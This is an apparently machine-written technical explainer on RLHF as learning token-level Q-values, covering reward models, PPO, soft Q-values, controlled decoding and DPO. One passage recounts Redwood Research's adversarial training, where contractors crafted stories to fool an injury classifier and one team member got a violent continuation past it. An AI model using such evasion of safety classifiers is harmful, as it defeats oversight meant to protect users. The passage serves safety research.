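# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as learning a Q-function over text, and what that framing assumes

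## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. It became the standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, but people usually judge the finished text. If someone rejects a 300-word answer, their judgment doesn't show which word spoiled it. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time, has long addressed such problems with the action-value, or Q-value, which is the total reward to expect after taking a certain action and then continuing in a specified way. The Q-value of a word measures how well the finished answer will do, on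 average, if the model writes that word next. Researchers disagree about how much of RLHF this description explains.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of them (50,257 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-text token.

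The prompt plus the tokens written so far form the prefix, and the finished response is the completion. The probability of a whole completion $y$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next token after a prefix. In RLHF, the policy is the language model.

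### The pipeline of 2019 to 2022

Three OpenAI papers established the classic form of RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on summarising Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to a wide range of requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

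InstructGPT's training began with imitation. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training penalises departures from it.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked four to nine completions, and every pair in a ranking counted as one comparison. The preference for comparisons over absolute scores goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores.

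To turn comparisons into a number that training can maximise, the developers fit a reward model: a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a completion and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one completion to another equal the difference of their rewards. For a preferred completion $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

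$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two completions have equal scores, the formula predicts that labelers will choose each one half the time. It predicts that they will choose a completion with a one-point lead 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset. Whether people's choices follow the formula is open to dispute.

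The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes completions, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores while charging it for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,c(x,y)\,\big]$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes the completion $y$, and the log-ratio $c(x,y)$ is $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ minus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta=0.02$, so a completion loses one point of reward if it has become $e^{50}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Over a completion of 100 tokens, this amounts to making each token about 1.65 times as likely.

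According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the output and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their story task, they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty also defined part of the task.

By 2026, newer recipes had replaced this three-stage one, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers now run many more rounds of training on far more data; Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, begins with about a million instruction examples. Much of the reinforcement learning uses tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Several developers, though far from all, train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one (nine specialists for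 Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4). Some recipes still use reward models fitted to human preferences; the last stage for DeepSeek R1 combined them with checkable rewards. A checker that marks only the final answer also gives its reward at the end of the text, so the formal description below applies to that training too.

### States, actions and one late reward

The formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for text in which each token is a decision.

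| Term | General meaning | In text generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The situation in which a choice falls | The prefix |
| Action | The choice | The next token |
| Transition | How the action changes the state | The token joins the end of the prefix |
| Reward | A number that follows each action | Zero until the end-of-text token, then the score of the completion |
| Return | The sum of rewards from some point on | The score of the completion |
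| Policy | A probability for each action in each state | The language model |

Text generation is an unusual decision process because the current state and the action fully determine the next state, which is always the old prefix with one more token. A voltage applied to a robot's motor, by contrast, may not move the arm exactly as intended, and a chess player's next position depends on the opponent's reply. Once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness in text generation comes from the policy's sampling of tokens. The "Markov" condition, that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, holds automatically because the state includes all the preceding text.

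Most reinforcement learning also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. RLHF normally sets $\gamma=1$, as in all three OpenAI papers. With a single reward at the end, discounting would make a long answer look worse than a short one of the same quality. At $\gamma=0.99$, the score of a 500-token answer would be worth less than 1% of its size at the first token.

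### Value, Q-value and advantage

Write $G$ for the return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the definitions in the undiscounted form that suits text:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G\mid s\,],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G\mid s,a\,],\qquad A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from prefix $s$ when policy $\pi$ generates the rest of the text. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when token $a$ follows $s$ and $\pi$ generates everything after it. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is how much better token $a$ is than the policy's average choice at that point.

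Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model has written "The capital of Australia is". The policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. Completions that continue from "Canberra" earn an average score of 2. Those that continue from "Sydney" average −1, though a few recover by correcting the mistake. The two Q-values are therefore 2 and −1, and the value of the prefix is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. Subtracting this value from each Q-value gives an advantage of 0.6 for "Canberra" and −2.4 for "Sydney". The advantages, weighted by their probabilities, always sum to zero.

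The superscript $\pi$ indicates that a Q-value depends on the policy as well as on the token and the prefix. If further training made the model correct itself every time it wrote "Sydney", the Q-value of "Sydney" would rise even though the raters' judgments had not changed.

Values at neighbouring steps constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how. With $s\cdot a$ for the prefix $s$ extended by the token $a$,

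$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^{\pi}(s\cdot a),\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where the value after the end-of-text token is zero. In general the first equation would need an average over the possible next states, but here there is only one. If the penalty is left aside, every reward before the last is zero, and the equation shrinks to $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=V^{\pi}(s\cdot a)$ for every token but the last: the Q-value of a token is simply the value of the prefix that now includes it.

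The KL penalty complicates this a little because it can be divided among the tokens. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log-ratio in the objective is a sum with one term per token. Q-values that include these per-token penalties are called soft Q-values.

### What PPO learns

All three OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, it works roughly as follows. The current policy generates a batch of completions and the reward model scores them. The algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for every token in the batch, then changes the network's parameters to make tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable.

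The "proximal" part limits how much one batch can change the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\begin{cases}\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t & \text{if }\hat A_t\ge 0\\ \max(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon)\,\hat A_t & \text{if }\hat A_t<0\end{cases}$$

so that with $\epsilon=0.2$, a common setting, nothing is gained by raising the probability of a good token beyond 1.2 times its old level, or by cutting that of a bad one below 0.8 times. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, this objective averaged 0.82. Without the clipping the average was −0.39.

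The advantages have to come from somewhere, and PPO gets them from a second network, the value function, which reads a prefix and predicts the return. The basic ingredient is the prediction error at one step,

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

which is positive when the newest token has improved the outlook. Generalized advantage estimation, the method in the 2015 paper, adds up the errors from step $t$ onward, giving later ones less weight by a factor $\lambda$ per step. At $\lambda=1$ the sum comes to the final return minus the predicted value of the prefix. That is right on average even if the value function is poor, but noisy, because the luck of every later token is mixed into it. At $\lambda=0$ only the single error $\delta_t$ remains, which is much less noisy and wrong wherever the value function is wrong. PPO still has this structure in recent work: *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization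 for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the clipping, describes the standard algorithm as using a learned value function in just this way.

### Whole responses, single tokens

In the classic RLHF pipeline, labelers compare whole responses, and the reward model learns to score them. PPO then learns a value for every prefix.

Papers on RLHF describe text generation both as a single decision and as a sequence of token-level decisions, sometimes within a few lines. Rafailov and colleagues call this combination "an interesting contradiction". Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", which means one choice and one payoff with no later state, but the same paragraph describes a KL penalty at each token and a value function. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, define the decision process token by token and then describe the full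 sequence as the action. In his later book, Lambert lists the absence of state transitions among the features that distinguish RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning.

A single reward at the end of a text is a mathematically valid reward function and, like any reward function, gives every prefix a value under every policy. But no labeler in this pipeline ever compared two half-written answers, so the value function's predictions about them are inferred from scores on finished text and from the way the policy tends to finish. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both initialized the value function with the reward model's parameters, so early in training, a network fitted to complete responses was estimating the value of partial ones.

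Accounts of token-level values start from a simple case in which a rater accepts or rejects the finished text, and a token's Q-value is the probability that the rater will accept it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model's logits already are a Q-function, and that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, fits that function to human choices. Defenders of the bandit view answer that the whole completion is the action, so values for single tokens are unnecessary. Other researchers hold that human feedback is itself a judgement of long-run value, so it is a mistake to treat it as a reward to be added up. These positions differ on whether a verdict on a whole text can be divided among its tokens, and on what that verdict measures.

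## How the probability that a text is accepted becomes an action-value

A rater reads a finished text and either accepts or rejects it. Set the reward to 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, with no earlier rewards and no discounting. The return $G$ is then always 0 or 1, and the average of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1. So for a prefix $s$, a next token $a$ and a policy $\pi$,

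$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G\mid s,a\,]=1\cdot P_{\pi}(\text{accept}\mid s,a)+0\cdot P_{\pi}(\text{reject}\mid s,a)=P_{\pi}(\text{accept}\mid s,a)$$

The Q-value of a token is the probability that the rater will accept the finished text, given the prefix, the token and the policy that generates the rest.

The same step applies outside language. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a random walk example, which the web page *Reinforcement Learning Exercise 6.6* reproduces. A walker starts in the middle of a row of positions and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The reward is 1 for leaving on the right and 0 otherwise, so the true value of each position is the probability of leaving on the right from there. With five positions, the values from left to right are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

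With text, chance enters through both the continuation and the rater. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that a rater accepts the finished text $y$. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid s\cdot a)\;p(s\cdot a\cdot z)$$

where $z$ runs over every way of finishing the text. The formula assumes that the text does end (developers cap the length, and can count a truncated text as rejected) and that the verdict depends only on the prompt and the finished text.

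This framing also assumes that the reward is the rater's verdict itself. The classic pipeline uses Bradley-Terry scores instead, and averaging those can rank tokens differently. Suppose each completed text is compared with a fixed rival whose score is 0. A risky token leads half the time to a text that scores 4 and half the time to one that scores −1, while a steady token always leads to a text that scores 1. The risky token has the higher average score, 1.5 against 1. But raters prefer its texts to the rival with probabilities 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63, and they prefer the steady token's text with probability 0.73. Maximising the expected score therefore favours the token whose texts raters would choose less often.

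### A prompt with two first tokens

Suppose a policy begins its answer to some prompt with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Raters accept any text that starts with A with probability 0.7. After B, one time in five the policy writes a text that raters always accept. The other four times it writes one that they accept with probability 0.25. The Q-values are

$$Q^{\pi}(\text{A})=0.7,\qquad Q^{\pi}(\text{B})=0.2\times 1.0+0.8\times 0.25=0.4$$

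The value of the prompt is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, the overall probability that raters accept a text from this policy.

When the policy writes its first token, the value moves from 0.55 to either 0.7 or 0.4 with equal probability. After B, it moves from 0.4 to 1.0 one time in five and to 0.25 otherwise, which still averages 0.4. The Bellman equation guarantees that the value at every prefix equals the average of the possible values after the next token, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The predicted value is therefore a martingale along texts that the policy writes itself, meaning that its expected change at each token is zero.

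This gives a simple check on a learned value function. If its predictions rise steadily on average over many texts from the policy it describes, it was too pessimistic at the start or is too optimistic near the end. On texts from any other source, the average prediction can drift even when the value function is accurate for its own policy. For example, if a new policy chose A 64% of the time and the value function still described the old policy, the average value would rise from 0.55 to 0.59 at the first token. A prefix's value predicts how one particular policy will finish the text, which is not the same as the prefix's quality.

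### Which policy writes the rest

B's value of 0.4 depends on the policy following B with a mediocre text four times out of five. If the policy always chose the best available continuation, B would be worth 1.0 and A would still be worth 0.7. These are the optimal Q-values, and they rank B above A, reversing the order under the current policy.

RLHF normally aims at something between the two, because it charges the policy for leaving the reference policy. Take the policy in the example as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the acceptance probability of the finished text as the reward, $r(y)=p(y)$. At any prefix, the best next-token probabilities maximise

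$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q_\beta(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

where the soft Q-value $Q_\beta(s,a)$ charges for every token after $a$ but not for $a$ itself. The solution and the value that it achieves are

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta},\qquad V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}$$

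Start from the last token, where the soft Q-value is just the reward, and work backwards. The soft Q-value of each earlier token is the soft value of the prefix that it creates, so the logarithm from one step cancels the exponential in the next. What remains is

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s,a\,\big]$$

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this formula. The formula is attractive because it describes the best penalised policy but needs only texts sampled from the reference policy. The cancellation works because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix. The formula would not hold in an environment with random transitions.

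For B at $\beta=0.25$, the formula gives 0.25 × log(0.2e⁴ + 0.8e¹) ≈ 0.64. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives 0.1 × log(0.2e¹⁰ + 0.8e²·⁵) ≈ 0.84. Every text after A has the same reward, so A's value is 0.7 for any $\beta$.

| How the text continues | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the policy normally writes | 0.70 | 0.40 | A |
| Best penalised policy, β = 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.64 | A |
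| Best penalised policy, β = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | B |
| Best continuation, no penalty | 0.70 | 1.00 | B |

The order flips at a $\beta$ of about 0.197. The 0.84 is now an acceptance probability minus a penalty. After B, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ writes the excellent text so reliably that raters accept its work 99.8% of the time, and its penalty is about 0.16.

The Q-value of B is therefore undefined until someone specifies the policy that continues the text. The same ratings of every finished text are consistent with both rankings, depending on that policy.

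The reward in the soft formula must be the average verdict on each text, $p(y)$. Putting individual raters' 0s and 1s inside the exponential would treat a lucky rating as something the policy could bring about. At $\beta=0.1$, this would give 0.96 for A and 0.91 for B, so A stays above B.

Some tasks leave no room for such disagreement. If a program checks a mathematical answer, every finished text is certain to pass or certain to fail, and the soft Q-value becomes

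$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\big(1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)$$

which rises whenever the reference policy's ordinary Q-value rises. Soft and ordinary Q-values then rank tokens identically at every $\beta$, though they space them differently. The optimal Q-value is nearly useless in this setting, because it equals 1 wherever an acceptable ending exists. A model that can write "that was a mistake, the answer is 12" has an acceptable ending almost everywhere.

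*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without discounting, the penalised problem is the same whether an action is a token or a whole completion. It also inverts the formula for $\pi^*$ to recover a soft Q-value from a policy and a value function. The view that a model's logits are a Q-function relies on the same step. The paper's algorithm did about as well as PPO at the RLHF objective on summaries and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model.

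### Conditioning on acceptance

Acceptance probabilities also answer a question that doesn't mention reward at all. Suppose someone collects many texts from the policy and keeps only those that a rater accepted. How often does each token appear among them? Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{accept})=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P_{\pi}(\text{accept}\mid s,a)}{P_{\pi}(\text{accept}\mid s)}=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{V^{\pi}(s)}$$

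Conditioning on acceptance multiplies each token's probability by its Q-value and renormalises. A token becomes more likely exactly when its advantage is positive. In the example, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64, and that of B falls to 0.36. After B, the probability of the excellent text rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

The Q-values here are those of the original policy, even though the conditioned model writes differently at every later step. This is consistent because each token's Q-value is the next prefix's value, so multiplying the ratios $Q/V$ over a whole text cancels the intermediate values and leaves $p(y)/V(x)$. Multiplying this by the original policy's probability for the text, $\pi(y)$, gives the conditioned model's probability, $\pi(y)\,p(y)/V(x)$.

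A second rater would accept only 67% of these texts, up from 55% for the original policy, because many of them passed only by getting a generous rater. Requiring more acceptances favors texts with high $p(y)$ more strongly, because $n$ independent raters all accept a text with probability $p(y)^n$. With up to four raters, A is still the more common first token among the texts they all accept. With five or more, B is more common, because every rater accepts B's excellent text, while each additional rater rejects 30% of A's remaining texts.

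*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule to any non-negative score on the finished text. The right weight for a prefix is the expected final score when the base model completes it, which equals the average of the weights one token later. The method keeps a pool of partial texts, copies those with high estimated weights and drops those with low ones. Zhao and colleagues used it to fill in missing passages, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and find a model's undesirable outputs.

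### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

The RLHF objective can produce this conditional distribution too. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

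The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. If the reward is the log of the acceptance probability, $r(y)=\log p(y)$, and $\beta=1$, then $\exp(r(y)/\beta)=p(y)$ and $\pi^*$ is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance. The soft Q-value becomes the log of the ordinary acceptance probability, so A again ends up at 0.64. A smaller penalty, $\beta=1/n$, corresponds to conditioning on $n$ acceptances.

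With $\beta=1$ and $p(y)$ itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, A's probability rises only to 0.56, and a text that every rater rejects keeps some probability. With $\log p(y)$, such a text has a reward of minus infinity, so its probability falls to zero.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference policy in this algebra as a prior, the reward as evidence, and training as approximating the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and they cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue where training on reward alone made outputs less fluent and less varied. They also cite generative distributional control, which gets comparable results by pulling a model towards a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.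 They infer that matching a target distribution explains RLHF's success, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for it.

The algebra is sound, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the proof, to imitate reinforcement learning for agents. The conclusion about frameworks is weaker. Korbak and colleagues treat each text as a whole and say that language models have no notion of state, but if prefixes are the states, the penalised problem is an ordinary soft reinforcement learning problem whose solution is the posterior. For a question with one right answer, a developer may also be happy for the model to give that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues respond that a spread of outputs is useful even then, since it shows how uncertain the model is and allows a vote among several samples. They acknowledge that their account has gaps. For example, it doesn't explain why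 expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

The equivalence also concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading, in which the reward is a log-likelihood, but says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance.

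### Steering a model with predicted acceptance

Bayes' rule gives a way to control a model without retraining it. A classifier learns to predict acceptance from a prefix, and its predictions are used to adjust the model's next-token probabilities. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) does this for attributes such as formality, topic and poetic form. It labels each finished text by whether it has the attribute, then trains a small classifier to predict that label from every prefix. At each step of generation, the program takes the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies each one's probability by the classifier's predicted probability for the extended prefix, and renormalises.

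Yang and Klein's cleanest test was completing rhyming couplets. Given the second-to-last line of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, GPT2-Medium had to write a line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence, and a rule-based program checked the result. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million samples from the same model. The steered model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the unsteered model. Automatic measures of grammar and fluency got worse, as expected under such a tight constraint. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the check is a poor measure of poetry, but it's a fair test of whether the method can meet a requirement that depends on how a line ends. One completion, for a line ending in "fear", put "pretty" before "clear", which placed the rhyme on the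 tenth syllable.

A predictor of this kind needs training on prefixes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full sequences can lead to poor choices when used on partial ones. Such a model may give a promising half-sentence a low score because it is unfinished.

The source of the training texts also matters, because it determines which policy continues each prefix. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that the FUDGE recipe learns the base model's value function if the base model wrote the training texts. Their method, controlled decoding, learns the same function from the averaging rule between neighbouring prefixes, so the texts can come from elsewhere. It then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the expected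 reward if the base model finishes the text after that token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A blockwise version samples several short continuations, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats.

When the reward was the length of the reply, the blockwise version with six candidates did about as well as generating 50 complete replies and keeping the best. When the reward came from human preferences, steering token by token barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. The blockwise version improved them substantially, but not as much as choosing the best of many complete replies. On finished replies, the learned predictor agreed with human choices on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied its training signal. Although a value is in principle specific to one policy, predictors trained on one base model worked well with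 larger ones in these tests.

Multiplying by $e^{\lambda V}$ generally gives different probabilities from Bayes' rule. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues used a log-probability as the reward, so their $V$ is an average of logarithms, while conditioning needs the logarithm of an average. In the A/B example with $\lambda=1$, controlled decoding would give A a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.64, because averaging logarithms lowers B's value sharply for its mediocre texts. Multiplying by $e^{\lambda V}$ is exact for the objective that Mudgal and colleagues set, which they describe as more restrictive than the usual one. That objective compares next tokens on the assumption that the unsteered base model writes the rest, which is false once the program steers every token.

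Zhou and colleagues give a starker example of the A/B reversal, using a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy gets a reward of 1 only 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Q-values are 0.1 for the left branch and 0.05 for the right. As the penalty shrinks, controlled decoding converges to the left branch and a reward of 0.1, while soft Q-values lead to the right branch and a reward of 1.

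Their experiments show a milder difference. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3 8B alone solved 69.1%. Controlled decoding raised this to 77.8% and soft Q-values to 78.4%, but controlled decoding moved the model much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 6.39 against 2.65. On the harder MATH problems with Llama 3.1 8B, controlled decoding scored 45.3% with a divergence of 26.8, and soft Q-values scored 46.7% with a divergence of 8.69. The difference is probably milder because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so ordinary and soft Q-values rank tokens in the same order. Controlled decoding then errs mainly by giving the better tokens too much weight. At $\beta=0.1$, raising a token's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 55 under controlled decoding and by 5 under the soft formula. The two methods also differ in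 how they learn, so the choice of Q-value may not account for the whole gap.

### Whole texts or single tokens

A program can condition on acceptance without estimating any Q-values by writing a whole text, discarding it if the rater rejects it, and trying again. This method, called rejection sampling, is exact, but it needs $1/V$ attempts on average for each accepted text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, compare it with applying accurate values at each token. In one of their examples, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a text passes only if it contains no c. At a length of 100, rejection sampling needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts per success. A program that has the value of each prefix rejects every c as soon as it is drawn, so it needs to draw only about 150 letters in total.

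The saving depends on accurate values. In the same example, Rohatgi and colleagues suppose the value estimate is slightly too high after every a. This biases each choice slightly towards a, and the bias accumulates. With an error of 10%, a text of 400 letters contains on average nine or ten too many a's, about one standard deviation. At 10,000 letters the excess is nearly five standard deviations, so an error that is harmless at one token leaves the distribution over whole texts hardly resembling the target.

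Rohatgi and colleagues also show that errors don't build up this way if the estimate obeys the averaging rule exactly, which makes it the true value function for some slightly different verdict. The error in the output then stays proportional to the error in the estimate. The faulty estimate breaks the rule because its value after an a is higher than the average of the estimates that follow. Learned value functions seldom satisfy the rule exactly, so they propose a sampler that sometimes backtracks by deleting tokens, which prevents the errors from growing with length.

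For short texts, plain rejection sampling is practical. In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began a project to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. It planned to train a classifier, resample continuations until the classifier approved one, and later use reinforcement learning, with the classifier as the reward, to train a single model to behave the same way. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report on the filtering stage in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

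GPT-Neo-2.7B, fine-tuned on fan fiction, added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt. A smaller model, deberta-v3-large, classified each proposed sentence, and the system tried up to 100 times to find one for which the classifier's estimated chance of an injury was below about 0.2%. The classifier rejected half or more of the proposed sentences, yet people comparing the filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, so the filter barely reduced quality. The rate of injuries fell from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, an estimate based on two missed cases among 100,033 labelled examples.

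Ziegler and colleagues describe the filtered system as the original generator conditioned on the classifier's approval, but the classifier's approval differs from a person's. They had paid contractors to write passages that fooled the classifier and had trained it on them. This training doubled the time contractors needed to fool it again but didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. Redwood Research later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. Using the project's editing tools, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

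## The view that a language model's own logits are a Q-function

Steering methods such as FUDGE and controlled decoding train a second network to predict how a text will turn out. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model's own logits can provide this prediction once direct preference optimization (DPO) has fitted them to people's choices. If they are right, DPO gives a developer a value for every token from comparisons between finished texts, without a reward model, a value network or new samples during training.

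### DPO derived token by token

Authors in this area use "Q" for two quantities, which causes much confusion. The best policy under the penalised objective depends on a token's soft Q-value and its probability under the reference policy. Some authors use "Q" for the soft Q-value alone, while others, including Rafailov and colleagues, also include the log of the reference probability. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) prove in *ShiQ* that both definitions lead to the same policy.

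| | Reference kept separate | Reference folded in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value | $Q_\beta(s,a)$ | $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q_\beta(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ |
| Best policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s))/\beta}$ | $e^{(\tilde Q(s,a)-V_\beta(s))/\beta}$ |
| Soft value | $\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}$ | $\beta\log\sum_a e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}$ |

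The claim about logits depends on the folded version having exactly the form of a softmax. If a program samples from the softmax of the logits $\ell(s,a)$, then $\beta\ell(s,a)$ can serve as $\tilde Q(s,a)$. But $\tilde Q$ combines a token's soft Q-value with its probability under the reference policy. If two tokens both have a soft Q-value of 0.7 and reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their folded values at $\beta=0.1$ are 0.69 and 0.47, although neither token leads to better text. The formulas below keep the reference policy separate.

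The derivation starts from the best policy in the table. Taking logs gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)-V_\beta(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is a soft advantage: how much better the token is than the prefix's soft value. The soft Bellman equation links the Q-value to the reward,

$$Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V_\beta(s_{t+1})$$

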